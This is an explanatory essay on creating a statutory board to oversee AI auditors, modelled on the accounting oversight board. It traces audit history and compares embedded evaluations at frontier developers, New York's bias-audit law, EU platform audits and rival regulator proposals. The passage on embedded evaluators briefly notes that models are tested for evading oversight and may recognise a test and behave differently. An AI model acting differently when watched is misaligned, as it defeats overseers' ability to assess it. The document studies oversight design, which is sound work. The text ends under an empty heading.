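# A statutory board to register, inspect and discipline AI auditors, on the model of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board

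## Why auditors came to be overseen by a statutory board

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB, or "the accounting board") is a private nonprofit corporation that oversees the firms that audit US public companies. Accountants had largely overseen themselves until Congress created the board in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, after accounting frauds at the energy company Enron and the telecoms company WorldCom. The act placed the board under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that regulates US securities markets.

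Some researchers and policymakers want a similar board for AI auditors, the outside people or organisations that check an AI developer's or deployer's systems, practices or claims and report a conclusion. Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Outsider Oversight*, surveyed thirteen audit schemes, from nursing homes to organic food, and cited the accounting board's experience in support of an oversight board for AI. This argument depends on AI auditing being similar to financial auditing, so it matters what went wrong in financial auditing and what Congress thought it was fixing.

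### What an audit is

An audit compares how something performs with how it is supposed to perform. In a financial audit, an outside accountant examines the entries in the accounts that a company's managers have prepared, and the evidence behind those entries. The accountant then gives an opinion on whether the accounts follow accounting rules.

Most of the people who rely on an auditor's opinion did not pay for it. Its purpose is to assure investors that they have good information about the business, according to *Financial Assurance* (2024), part of a report on AI accountability from the NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency. An investor cannot walk into a warehouse and count the stock, so the auditor does it instead. In *In the Arena*, a speech to accounting academics, a PCAOB board member recalled that the Supreme Court in 1984 called the independent accountant a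 "public watchdog".

Auditors conventionally distinguish three types of audit by who does the checking:

- In a first-party audit, a company checks its own products. Many in-house AI ethics teams do this.
- In a second-party audit, a customer or other contractual partner does the checking, or hires someone to do it, usually to see whether the supplier has kept to the contract. A city that tests facial recognition software for bias before buying it is an example.
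- In a third-party audit, an ostensibly independent outsider does the work, typically against standards fixed beforehand. Audits of public companies belong here.

The word "ostensibly" matters in that last definition. Raji and colleagues argue that if the auditee (the company under audit) picks and pays the auditor, decides what the auditor may see and can ignore the result, the audit may differ from a first-party audit in name only.

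### The client who pays

Public companies choose and pay their own auditors. This arrangement, known as auditee-pays, can discourage auditors from reporting a client's errors. Suppose an audit firm earns $5 million a year from one client, partly for the audit and partly for consulting. This year the auditor finds that the client has booked $40 million of sales too early. The client's finance chief still wants a clean opinion and mentions that the company could hire another firm.

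Suppose the auditor thinks it has a 50% chance of losing the client if it insists on a correction. Insisting would then cost it an expected $2.5 million in the first year alone. If it stays quiet, the harm falls on investors, and the auditor suffers only if somebody finds out. With a 5% chance of exposure and $30 million in damages, fines and lost business, staying quiet would cost it an expected $1.5 million, $1 million less than insisting.

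More generally, an auditor gains by staying silent whenever *q* × *F* is greater than *p* × *L*, where *q* is the added chance of losing the client by speaking up, *F* the fees at stake, *p* the chance of exposure and *L* the loss that exposure would bring. Defenders of auditee-pays argue that *L* is large because an audit firm sells its reputation. That is a fair point about the firm, but a weaker one about the partner in charge of the account, whose own income and standing may depend on a single client. The possible remedies change different terms of the formula. Inspecting auditors' work raises *p*, punishing bad work raises *L*, and taking the choice of auditor away from the auditee lowers *q*.

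There is decent evidence that the problem is real and extends beyond accountancy. The strongest evidence Raji and colleagues cite is a two-year randomised trial of environmental audits, in which auditors reported more accurately when they were paid from a common pool rather than by the firms they audited. Car owners who can choose their inspection station tend to choose lenient ones. An analysis of nearly 17,000 supplier audits found that monitors went easier on factories they had inspected before. In financial auditing, one study found lower-quality audits where clients had signalled that they would buy other services later. The last three findings are observational. However, another study found that the hope of selling other services could lower the quality of audits required by law, but did not affect the expert reports that the same kind of firm wrote for takeover targets. The direction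 of the effect is clear enough, but its size in any particular trade is much less clear.

### How accountants policed themselves

US law did not always require audits. The New York Stock Exchange began to demand them of newly listed companies in 1932, after the crash of 1929, and the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 turned the demand into federal law. The next seventy years, as told by Williams (2021), in *The Alchemy of Effective Auditor Regulation*, went by in a cycle of scandal and partial repair. (Williams, a law professor, worked at the accounting board for fifteen years as a deputy director and is not an admirer of how it turned out.)

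The first big failure came at McKesson & Robbins, whose president, a convicted fraudster living under an alias, had invented about $21 million of assets. Price Waterhouse audited the company and missed the fraud because the president had recorded the fake assets as inventory, which auditors then checked only on paper. The SEC found that Price Waterhouse had followed normal practice, which meant the practice was inadequate. In 1941 the SEC began requiring auditors to state in their opinions whether they had followed "generally accepted" auditing standards, but it left the profession to write those standards.

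In June 1970 the Penn Central railroad collapsed in what was then the largest US bankruptcy. Its managers had a policy of maximising reported income, which its auditor, Peat Marwick, knew about but did not mention in its reports. The remedy this time was the audit committee, a group of company directors, separate from management, who would appoint the auditor and hear from it directly. In 1973 investigators found that the insurer Equity Funding had been inventing policies and booking the premiums as income. Its auditors had seen the inconsistencies but still signed off on the accounts, and three of them went to prison.

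By then Congress had lost patience. The staff of a Senate subcommittee under Lee Metcalf published a study in December 1976, and the subcommittee issued its own report in November 1977. Both are known as the Metcalf Report. The staff accused the SEC of "an extraordinary delegation of public authority and responsibility to narrow private interests". The subcommittee wanted a body with power to set standards, review the quality of public-company audits and publish reports on firms that fell short, under a board that the large accounting firms could not control. Even John Biegler, the head of Price Waterhouse, thought that firms with public clients should register with the SEC, publish their results and top partners' pay, and submit to periodic reviews. Most of these proposals became features of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board twenty-five years later.

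The profession fought off the proposals and offered peer review instead. In 1977 its main association, the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, set up an SEC Practice Section for firms that audited public companies. Member firms would examine one another's audit work and give feedback. From 1978 a Public Oversight Board oversaw the reviews and reported to the public and the SEC. Its members were former officials, lawyers, bankers and academics from outside accountancy. The firms' dues to the section paid for the board.

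This was a substantive change because it made whole firms answerable, where earlier professional discipline had dealt with individual accountants, and because it brought in outsiders. But a firm could decline to join, and reviewers had little reason to be harsh on competitors when they would soon be under review themselves. The auditor's basic incentives also stayed the same.

Those incentives were evident again within a few years. Arthur Young gave Penn Square, an Oklahoma bank, a qualified opinion on its 1980 accounts, meaning one with reservations. The bank dismissed the firm and hired Peat Marwick, which gave the next year's accounts a clean opinion. Three months later the bank was insolvent, and the losses spread to Chase Manhattan and Continental Illinois. Two savings and loan companies also changed auditors when theirs refused to let them postpone recognising losses. The new firm allowed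 it, and the SEC later sanctioned three of its partners. The practice became known as "opinion shopping". Congress held hearings, and the SEC and the accountants' institute tightened some rules but left the structure of oversight in place. In its 1985–86 annual report, the Public Oversight Board urged Congress not to legislate until it had seen how the profession's own reforms worked.

### Enron, Andersen and WorldCom

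In late 2001, it emerged that Enron had overstated its profits by $1.5 billion. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, was one of the five largest accounting firms in the world and had been collecting consulting fees from Enron as well as audit fees. Raji and colleagues report a widely held view that fear of losing such a lucrative client contributed to the reckless accounting. When Andersen's staff learned that the SEC was asking questions, they began to shred Enron audit records. Frauds at WorldCom, another Andersen client, and at the conglomerate Tyco came to light soon afterwards.

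Accounts of the damage often cite stock market losses. The accounting board's chairman, Logothetis (2026), in *Chairman Logothetis Statement on the PCAOB’s Draft Strategic Goals and Objectives*, mentioned the failures alongside a fall in the value of US shares from about $18 trillion to $11 trillion, and Williams cites a loss of almost $8.5 trillion between March 2000 and September 2002. These figures show how frightened investors were, but they do not measure what bad audits cost, because the slide began with the end of the dot-com boom, more than a year before anyone outside Enron had much reason to doubt its books.

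Logothetis also said that independent audit oversight "did not exist" before the Act. That is too strong, given that the Public Oversight Board had been at it since 1978. The SEC's own diagnosis in 2002 was more precise. It listed five faults in the old system:

1. The funding of oversight was unreliable.
2. Peer reviews were inconsistent.
3. Membership was voluntary.
4. Sanctions did not work.
5. Proceedings were closed to the public.

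Auditors therefore already had an overseer, but it had no compulsory powers and depended on the firms it oversaw. This list is probably more useful than the story of Enron to anyone designing a board for AI auditors, because each item is a design choice they could easily repeat.

### What the Sarbanes-Oxley Act created

The SEC planned to fix these faults by rule, through one or more private "public accountability boards". Congress took the matter over and legislated for a single board, keeping much of the SEC's plan. In the wording of the SEC's *Order Approving Public Company Accounting Oversight Board Budget* (2026), the board exists to protect investors and to further the public interest in "informative, accurate, and independent audit reports". The PCAOB lists four duties:

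- Registration: a firm must be on the board's list before it may audit a public company.
- Standards: the board writes or adopts the rules for how auditors work, including rules on ethics, independence and firms' internal quality control.
- Inspection: the board's own staff examine a selection of each inspected firm's audits, and the firm's arrangements for keeping its audits up to standard.
- Discipline: the board investigates firms and individuals and punishes violations.

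In 2010 Congress extended the remit to the auditors of broker-dealers, the firms that trade securities for customers or for themselves.

Congress seems to have kept the tasks of the earlier oversight system but changed who performed them and whether a firm could refuse. Standards, reviews and discipline all existed before 2002, and Williams regards the new board as the old system, with the functions of the practice section and the Public Oversight Board given to one body and adjusted with hindsight. But compulsory registration and the use of full-time inspectors in place of competitors directly address two of the SEC's five complaints, and a fee set by statute addresses a third.

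The Act made audit firms rotate the lead partner on each client, but it let companies keep selecting and paying their auditors. The accounting board is therefore an attempt to make this arrangement tolerable by making auditors more likely to be caught for bad work and raising the penalties when they are. Its record is evidence about that remedy, but provides little evidence about what would happen if someone else hired the auditor.

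At the end of 2025 the board had 1,444 registered firms, down from 1,544 a year earlier, but only 581 of them did any of the audit work it oversees, according to Accounting Today's *Most PCAOB-registered firms don't do audits* (2026). Inspectors visited more than 200 firms in 2025 and reviewed over 880 audits. The board's 2026 budget is $362.1 million, and the PCAOB's *Statement in Support of the Board’s 2026 Budget* projects a staff of 817 at the end of the year. Most of the money comes from the companies whose accounts need auditing, which also pay their auditors but, unlike their auditors, cannot choose their auditors' overseer. Ho (2025), in *PCAOB Slashes 2026 Budget, Board Member Salaries in Historic Move*, puts these companies' share of the 2026 fees at $280.3 million and broker-dealers' share at $25.7 million.

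### Overseeing auditors is not auditing companies

The accounting board has a staff of about 800, too few to audit every listed company in the United States, and it does not try to audit any of them. In the warehouse example, the company says how much stock it holds. The auditor counts a sample and records the count in the engagement file, the working papers behind that audit. The board's inspector reads the file and judges whether the count was good enough to support the auditor's opinion. If it was not, the inspector has found a fault in the auditor's work, even though the stock may all be there. The company and the SEC are responsible for correcting the company's accounts.

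An oversight board for AI auditors would likewise review the auditors' work rather than test AI systems itself. Its inspectors would read the records of an auditor who had tested a model for dangerous abilities or a hiring tool for bias, and judge whether the tests supported the auditor's conclusion. That keeps the overseer small, but the board can do nothing until there are audits to inspect and agreement on what makes a good one. When the PCAOB was created in 2002, the law had required financial audits for 68 years, and auditors had been working to written standards for about 60.

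## How AI audits are done and checked today

Outside auditors already examine some AI systems, in a few places because the law requires it and elsewhere because the developer has agreed. Some US states have started to register or designate AI auditors, but AI auditors' engagement files are rarely inspected. An overseer can catch an auditor's careless work, but has little to inspect if the auditee refuses access or never orders an audit. The remedy for those problems is a stronger duty on the auditee.

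### Evaluators inside the frontier developers

Frontier developers are the companies that build the most capable AI models. Outside evaluators used to test these models mainly just before release. According to OpenAI's *strengthening safety with external testing*, the company has supported such tests since it launched GPT-4, and the outside tests of GPT-5 covered hacking, planning laboratory work and evading oversight.

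In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deceptive behaviour, gives three reasons why such tests are not enough. A model can do damage inside a company long before release. Many risks depend on how the company monitors and controls its models, which nobody can learn from the model alone. And a model may recognise a test and behave differently.

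In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving embedded evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" (quoted in Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Sam Altman then made the same pledge for OpenAI.

Both companies have since named their evaluators. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists METR, a nonprofit that assesses frontier models, along with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November 2026, lists METR, Apollo, the nonprofit research lab Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models. Each developer chose its own evaluators and agreed terms with each one separately.

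The table compares three of these arrangements. Anthropic's redaction terms come from a Ukrainian news report, Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026). The other terms come from Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), statements quoted by Mowshowitz, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

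| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | Six people, ongoing | Six people, four months | Six weeks |
| Access | Company laptops, offices and internal tools, much as Anthropic's own risk teams have | Selected models, training checkpoints, training data and monitoring records | A handful of models, selected evaluations and transcripts; OpenAI decides on any further requests |
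| What the company can have removed | Information in preset categories, such as customer data and model architectures | Confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| What the evaluator may say about it | Whether it thinks a redaction was justified | How redactions affect its conclusions | Which requests OpenAI declined, and whether restrictions affected its conclusions |

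OpenAI's terms also limit what evaluators can publish. Transluce will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it cannot publish results about such models. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, an engineer might tell Apollo that a monitoring system was switched off for a fortnight. If OpenAI declines to attest to this and Apollo cannot access the logs, Apollo can report only that OpenAI declined and how that limits its conclusions. OpenAI can also ask evaluators to delay publication.

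Transluce notes that its access is not comparable to an employee's, and Mowshowitz argues that the programme as a whole falls short of Altman's pledge. In December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* reported that other researchers had warned the limits on access could leave Apollo without a definitive finding.

### Who pays, and what an evaluator can lose

Having companies pay their own auditors has caused much trouble in accountancy, and AI auditing only partly follows that arrangement. METR is funded by donations. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no payment from Anthropic for its autumn assessment, though it accepted free use of Anthropic's models. Transluce is also unpaid, but OpenAI covers computing costs and provides equipment and desks.

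Goodfire is harder to classify because its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, which makes its work look more like a second-party audit. Mowshowitz compares it to contract work. He also cites a press report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned the idea down.

But an evaluator that earns no fees can still lose its access, so access replaces fees in the formula for when an auditor gains by staying silent. An organisation that exists to assess frontier models has a lot to lose if the few companies that build them stop letting it in. Anthropic says evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Operational independence is difficult for a team that works on the company's laptops and in its offices.

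Gyges argues that METR would probably fail the independence rules that apply to accountants. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges adds that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has.

METR has nonetheless been willing to disagree with Anthropic in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The review, which appeared after Gyges's article, counts against the suspicion that METR would simply go along with its host, but it does not answer the point about authority.

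### What readers cannot check

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the clearest test of the new arrangements so far. It examines how much AI is speeding up AI research at the company. METR assigned the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff to the work for eleven weeks. They interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and AI use.

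METR concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving on well-specified tasks at about twice their earlier rate, but said it would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times. Part of the evidence is public. Scores on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4.

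Given that spread, the other evidence matters, but Anthropic redacted what METR called "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it did so because the material could help competitors move faster. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions, and it listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. For this report, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, which is broader than the preset categories it had announced three weeks earlier.

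Even so, the terms have improved. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed another part of the same risk report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, under an older agreement that let Anthropic veto publication. Their only source was the company's internal report. Anthropic redacted nothing, and they changed none of their conclusions. A company can therefore hold broad rights without using them, but readers can rely on that only when the evaluator is free to say so.

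An oversight board could help most with evidence that readers cannot see. Its inspectors, bound to secrecy, could read METR's complete file and judge whether "about twice" was a fair conclusion from evidence open to several interpretations. At present, readers have to trust METR on this. A board could also set rules on staff ties and shared offices, and require evaluators to state how deeply they had looked, as a proposed scale of AI Assurance Levels would.

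The board could not make OpenAI give Apollo more access. Because developers take part voluntarily, they can set the scope of the work, refuse requests, ban the publication of results about internal models and end the whole arrangement. An inspector could usefully mark an evaluator down for drawing a firm conclusion from limited access, but only a law or a binding contract would give the evaluator more access.

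### Hiring software before the law

HireVue sells software that assesses job applicants through recorded interviews. In January 2021 it announced that ORCAA, the mathematician Cathy O'Neil's auditing consultancy, had audited its assessments and found that they worked as advertised on fairness and bias. But Alex Engler of the Brookings Institution read the audit and wrote in *Independent auditors are struggling to hold AI companies accountable* (2021) that ORCAA had looked at one narrow use of the product. It had not examined the facial analysis or the predictions of job performance, which had drawn much of the criticism.

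Pymetrics, which screened applicants with computer games, let computer scientists at Northeastern University examine its code. Christo Wilson and colleagues describe the work in *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (2021). They checked whether the software enforced the four-fifths rule, a US guideline under which every group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the highest group's, and concluded that it did. This was a serious technical audit of a narrow claim. But Pymetrics funded it, several Pymetrics employees co-authored the paper, and the researchers did not test whether success in the games predicted success in a job.

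In both cases the auditors may have answered their question correctly, but the client helped choose the question, and HireVue also influenced how the findings were presented to the public. A board could require auditors to state prominently what they had left out and to object publicly when a client overstates their findings, but it could not have made either company order a broader audit.

### New York's bias-audit law

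New York City requires this kind of audit by law. Local Law 144, which the city adopted in 2021 and began enforcing in July 2023, applies to employers and employment agencies that use an "automated employment decision tool" to screen people for jobs or promotions. They may use the tool only if an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year, and they must first publish a summary of the results and give candidates at least ten business days' notice. The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for later ones.

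The audit is mostly arithmetic. For each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of them, the auditor computes an impact ratio:

impact ratio = selection rate of the group ÷ selection rate of the most selected group

If a tool passes 200 of 500 men (40%) and 120 of 400 women (30%), the ratio for women is 0.30 ÷ 0.40, or 0.75, which fails the four-fifths rule. Under Local Law 144 the employer must publish this ratio but may keep using the tool, although ordinary discrimination law still applies. If a tool gives scores instead of a pass or fail, the auditor calculates the ratio from the share of each group that scores above the median.

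Auditors do have to make some judgements. They may leave out a group that makes up less than 2% of the data, and in some circumstances they may use test data or data from other employers. The city's rules disqualify anyone who helped to build, sell or use the tool, who works for the employer or the vendor, or who has a financial interest in either. But the auditee can choose and pay the auditor, and the rules set no test of competence. Employers do not have to file their audits with the city.

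The way the law is written makes it uncertain how many employers comply. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers were not necessarily breaking the law. Some may not use such tools, and others may have decided that theirs fall outside the definition, which covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. Wright and colleagues called the result "null compliance" because an outsider cannot tell whether a missing report or notice is lawful.

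The New York State Comptroller's December 2025 review of enforcement found that the city was doing little to detect non-compliance. The agency responsible, the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, relied mainly on complaints and had received two in about two years. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's helpline about hiring tools, three-quarters of the calls did not reach the right place. The department had examined 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations.

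These failures are almost entirely on the auditee's side of the system. Even a perfect inspector of auditors would have read the 18 reports that Wright and colleagues found and learned nothing about the other 373 employers. The city needed a definition that was harder to escape, a filing requirement and an agency that actively looked for violations.

Lara Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners for *Auditing Work* (2024) and heard wide disagreement about who counted as a legitimate auditor, and complaints that data was hard to get. A board could settle who counts as a legitimate auditor and check choices such as which groups an auditor left out. That would probably improve the published ratios somewhat, but it would not help people applying to an employer that had decided the law did not apply.

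### Platform audits in the European Union

The EU's Digital Services Act puts much stronger duties on the auditee. Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must pay for an independent audit every year. The audit covers their duties under the act, including the duty to assess and reduce "systemic risks" such as harm to elections or to children. It is partly an AI audit, because it includes recommender systems and automated content moderation. The company must give the auditor access to relevant data and premises. If the report is not fully positive, the company must respond to any recommendations within a month.

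The first audit reports under the EU's Digital Services Act appeared in late 2024. EY audited Meta and Google, KPMG audited TikTok, the consultancy FTI Consulting audited X, and the AI governance company Holistic AI audited Wikipedia. Each platform chose its own auditor. The act bars an auditor from selling the platform related non-audit services in the twelve months before or after the audit, from auditing the same platform for more than ten years in a row, and from taking fees that depend on the result. These rules address the hope of selling consulting work, which compromised Andersen's audits of Enron.

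For each duty, the auditor's conclusion is "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative", and a single negative makes the overall opinion negative. A platform that files one report badly can therefore get the same overall opinion as one that ignores risks to children, and readers have to read the individual conclusions to tell them apart.

Comparing auditors is harder still, because some audit questions require judgment. It is fairly easy to check whether a platform has published a list of its advertisements, but a firm of accountants and an AI consultancy could both work honestly and disagree about whether it has done enough about risks to elections. Readers cannot easily tell from the published reports alone whether a harsher conclusion reflects a worse platform, a stricter auditor or a different standard.

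Platforms may remove confidential information from the published version, but they must send the full report to the European Commission and the national regulator, and explain what they removed. Nothing in the agreements at Anthropic and OpenAI goes that far. The Commission can also demand information from the auditors and fine them for misleading answers.

However, the Commission has these powers in order to investigate platforms. The act gives no one the job of regularly sampling the auditors' files, comparing how EY and FTI tested the same duty, or barring a firm whose work is poor. National authorities inspect accounting firms' audits of company accounts but not their platform audits, and FTI and Holistic AI are not accounting firms. An oversight board would have more to do here than under any of the other arrangements, because the audits happen every year, the files exist and the law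 already gives the auditors access. It could start with cases where an auditor passed a platform on a duty and the Commission later found a breach, and check whether the auditor had missed the evidence or the platform had changed since the audit.

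## Who has proposed a board for AI auditors, and what kind

Most people who cite the accounting board as a model for AI want only some of its four functions: registration, standards, inspection and discipline. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) contains the fullest proposal, which covers all four. The chief executive of Google DeepMind has made the main rival proposal, for a new body that would test AI models directly. The White House has considered a similar idea.

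### Early proposals

Raji and colleagues based their proposal for an oversight board on a comparison of audit schemes in other fields. In six of the ten third-party schemes they examined, the auditee chose and paid a private auditor, who had to be accredited, meaning officially found competent. Only two of the six, for company accounts and for greenhouse gas reports in California, also required auditors to rotate. In the other four schemes, which included nursing homes and clinical trials, public agencies did the checking.

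Raji and colleagues propose a board that would monitor AI auditors, decide what an audit should cover and set the standards for it. The board could also discipline auditors, make them rotate and stop them selling other services to the companies they audit. They leave open whether it would be part of a public agency or a separate public-interest institution.

Besides the board, they see significant benefits in two further ways to deal with conflicts of interest: having a regulator or an accreditation body choose each auditor, or paying auditors from a central fund. This goes further than the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. A randomised trial supports this half of the proposal, which a legislature would leave out if it created only the board.

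NTIA, a US government agency, considered the idea in a 2024 report but did not recommend it. The report described the PCAOB's duties and judged that financial auditing's mix of private standard-setters and government supervision had been "relatively effective". It then listed ideas from public comments "for possible adoption" in AI, including audit oversight boards, similar to the PCAOB, that would train auditors, assess their qualifications and settle conflicts of interest. The listed proposal does not include inspection.

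Another idea on the list, which would probably matter more, is for public companies that develop or use AI to assess their internal controls over AI risk every year, and for auditors to attest to the assessment. That would give a board a regular supply of audits to inspect. The accounting firm PwC, which could expect to sell many of those audits, was among the supporters of the financial model and called it the "gold standard" in its comments.

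In *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards*, Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2024) propose a board whose only job would be to write guidance for AI auditors and keep it up to date. They think fixed standards can do harm. ChatGPT, for example, gained new underlying models and image generation in less than a year, so a standard written for its launch would soon have missed much of what it could do.

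A numerical limit can also become a target. If a standard lets a model give dangerous answers to 5% of test questions, a developer whose model does so on 12% has a reason to bring that down to 5% but little reason to go further. Once the test questions are public, they can end up in the next model's training data.

Manheim and colleagues would therefore rely mainly on principles, with some minimum rules and guidance on applying both as new questions arise. The Financial Accounting Standards Board, which writes US accounting rules, already issues guidance of this kind. Working groups would handle particular uses of AI, such as medicine and law enforcement. Manheim and colleagues want developers, auditors and governments to push for the board together, but do not say who would pay for it.

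The weakness of this proposal is that auditors could ignore the guidance. For example, Manheim and colleagues want the confidentiality agreements between auditors and developers to be public, so that readers know what an auditor may not say, but they admit that auditors find it hard to insist on this when negotiating with a developer. If the board can only give advice, an auditor who follows it may lose the work. A board that could punish auditors for signing secret agreements would help, because a developer would struggle to find a more accommodating auditor.

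### An auditor of auditors

Brundage and colleagues want governments to create a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" modeled on the PCAOB. It would oversee audits of developers whose systems are no more than a year behind the best available. The audits would examine how a whole company manages safety and security, including how it uses unreleased models internally. The 48 co-authors, not all of whom endorse every claim, include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, whose work such a board would inspect.

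The board would set baseline standards, check whether auditors met them, and grant and withdraw accreditation. It could fine auditors for serious violations or refer them to the authorities. Governments would have the final say on its standards. As a private body, it could pay more than governments do, which matters because AI companies want to hire the same people.

The board's inspections might go deeper than the PCAOB's. A PCAOB inspector normally reads the auditor's file. Brundage and colleagues suggest methods that include re-performance, in which a second auditor with equivalent access repeats the audit.

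The board might also settle disputes over redactions, which could be among its most useful powers. METR could not settle such disputes when it worked at Anthropic. Brundage and colleagues would send them to arbitration, or to a standard-setting body once one exists.

Brundage and colleagues argue that companies that assess themselves are "grading their own homework", and that governments may lack the expertise and speed to do all the checking. Private auditors could supply both, but companies would shop for a lenient auditor if the standards were too loose, and audits would turn into box-ticking if the standards were too rigid. Brundage and colleagues would therefore set fixed goals for audits and let the methods change. This is close to what Manheim and colleagues want, with penalties added.

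Several governments would appoint and remove the board's members, its funding would come from diverse sources, and people from outside the AI and auditing industries would hold a significant share of the seats, so that no one government or industry could control it. This could make the board's standards credible abroad, but a legislature may be reluctant to let foreign appointees fine domestic firms. Brundage and colleagues suggest that standards could vary by country, which would only partly ease the problem.

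The board would also need a steady supply of audits. Brundage and colleagues suggest that governments start by requiring audits of the AI they buy, especially for uses such as health and defence. But they acknowledge that not every frontier developer sells to governments.

Deciding what auditors should check is a harder problem. Brundage and colleagues note that existing laws generally require developers to have safety policies but set few substantive standards for them. Unless audit standards go beyond those policies, an auditor could confirm that a company had followed a weak policy, and the board could find that the auditor had done good work, without anyone assessing whether the policy was adequate.

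Because legislation may take time, they also propose stopgaps. AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers would pay for independent reviews of audit quality, with public reports at least every quarter. AI evaluators would also set up an accreditation programme. This resembles the accountants' voluntary scheme before 2002. It may still be worth doing, provided nobody uses it as a reason to postpone the law, as the Public Oversight Board did in the 1980s.

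### A FINRA for AI

Demis Hassabis's *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* (July 2026) proposes a different kind of body, modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that supervises US brokers. The industry funds FINRA and the SEC oversees it. FINRA deals with brokers rather than their auditors, and a similar AI body would deal directly with developers.

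The process would work like this:

1. The body chooses a set of benchmarks and a threshold. Any model that meets the threshold counts as "Frontier-class", and its maker as a "Frontier Lab".
2. The developer shares the model with the body up to 30 days before release.
3. The body tests it, together with federal agencies and the US National Labs, for dangerous abilities in areas such as hacking and biology. It may also look for signs of deception.
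4. If a critical vulnerability appears after release, the developer and the body work on it together.

Sharing would be voluntary at first. Once the tests had proved effective, models would have to pass them before being deployed in the United States. The body would revise its tests perhaps every quarter, initially in consultation with developers, and would later use secret tests of its own. It could also coordinate a slowdown in development. Industry would probably provide most of the money, and the board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source AI.

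Outside auditors have only a small part in this plan. Hassabis suggests that the body could promote "an ecosystem of third-party auditors" to help with assessments and new tests, but he doesn't assign anyone to check their work.

The plan quickly won praise from OpenAI's Sam Altman, Microsoft's Satya Nadella and others, according to Peers in *Hassabis' AI Standards Idea Gets Support*. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reports that within days the Trump administration was considering an independent regulator of the same kind. 杨's *报道：美国考虑设立独立AI监管机构，对顶级AI模型进行安全审查* adds that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped draw up the proposal, under which industry would fund the regulator and the SEC would supervise it. The kinds of tests the regulator would run were still unclear.

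Anthropic's Dario Amodei prefers a federal agency, like the Federal Aviation Administration, that could block releases from the agency's first day, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). That would eliminate the voluntary stage.

Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, compare industry funding to the way bond issuers paid the agencies that rated their bonds before the 2008 financial crisis. They also warn that developers currently decide whether to grant access, that the science of assessing frontier models is unsettled, and that a body with early access to every leading model would be a prime target for spies.

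Their remedy is to split up the work. Industry would pay for shared testing tools but have no part in defining "safe". Institutions with a record of public-interest work, such as the research organisation RAND, would run the evaluations. Developers would commit both money and access for several years, so that they could not quietly withdraw either one. This brings the plan closer to ordinary auditing, in which auditors work to standards that someone else has written, but nobody would inspect the evaluators' work.

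In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, the law professor Stavros Gadinis (2026) objects to the government's role. He writes that by September the Treasury wanted the new body to report to a Treasury official. He also argues that since the Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter* in June 2026, every federal agency except the Federal Reserve has answered to the White House, so an AI regulator would too.

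Gadinis would prefer an independent written standard that auditors would check each developer against. His example is the body that writes international accounting standards. The accounting profession set it up in 1973 and ran it until 2001, when its members became full-time and gave up their ties to accounting firms. Since 2009 a group of securities regulators has been able to veto appointments to the body but has had no other power over it. His argument also counts against copying the PCAOB exactly, because the SEC appoints its members.

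FINRA's independence is also in question. In November 2026 it asked the SEC to let industry representatives hold a majority on its board, according to Bureaucracy Times' *FINRA Seeks to Reverse Public-Majority Governance Rules* (2026). That would undo a safeguard dating from a 1996 enforcement action against FINRA's predecessor.

### Testing models or overseeing auditors

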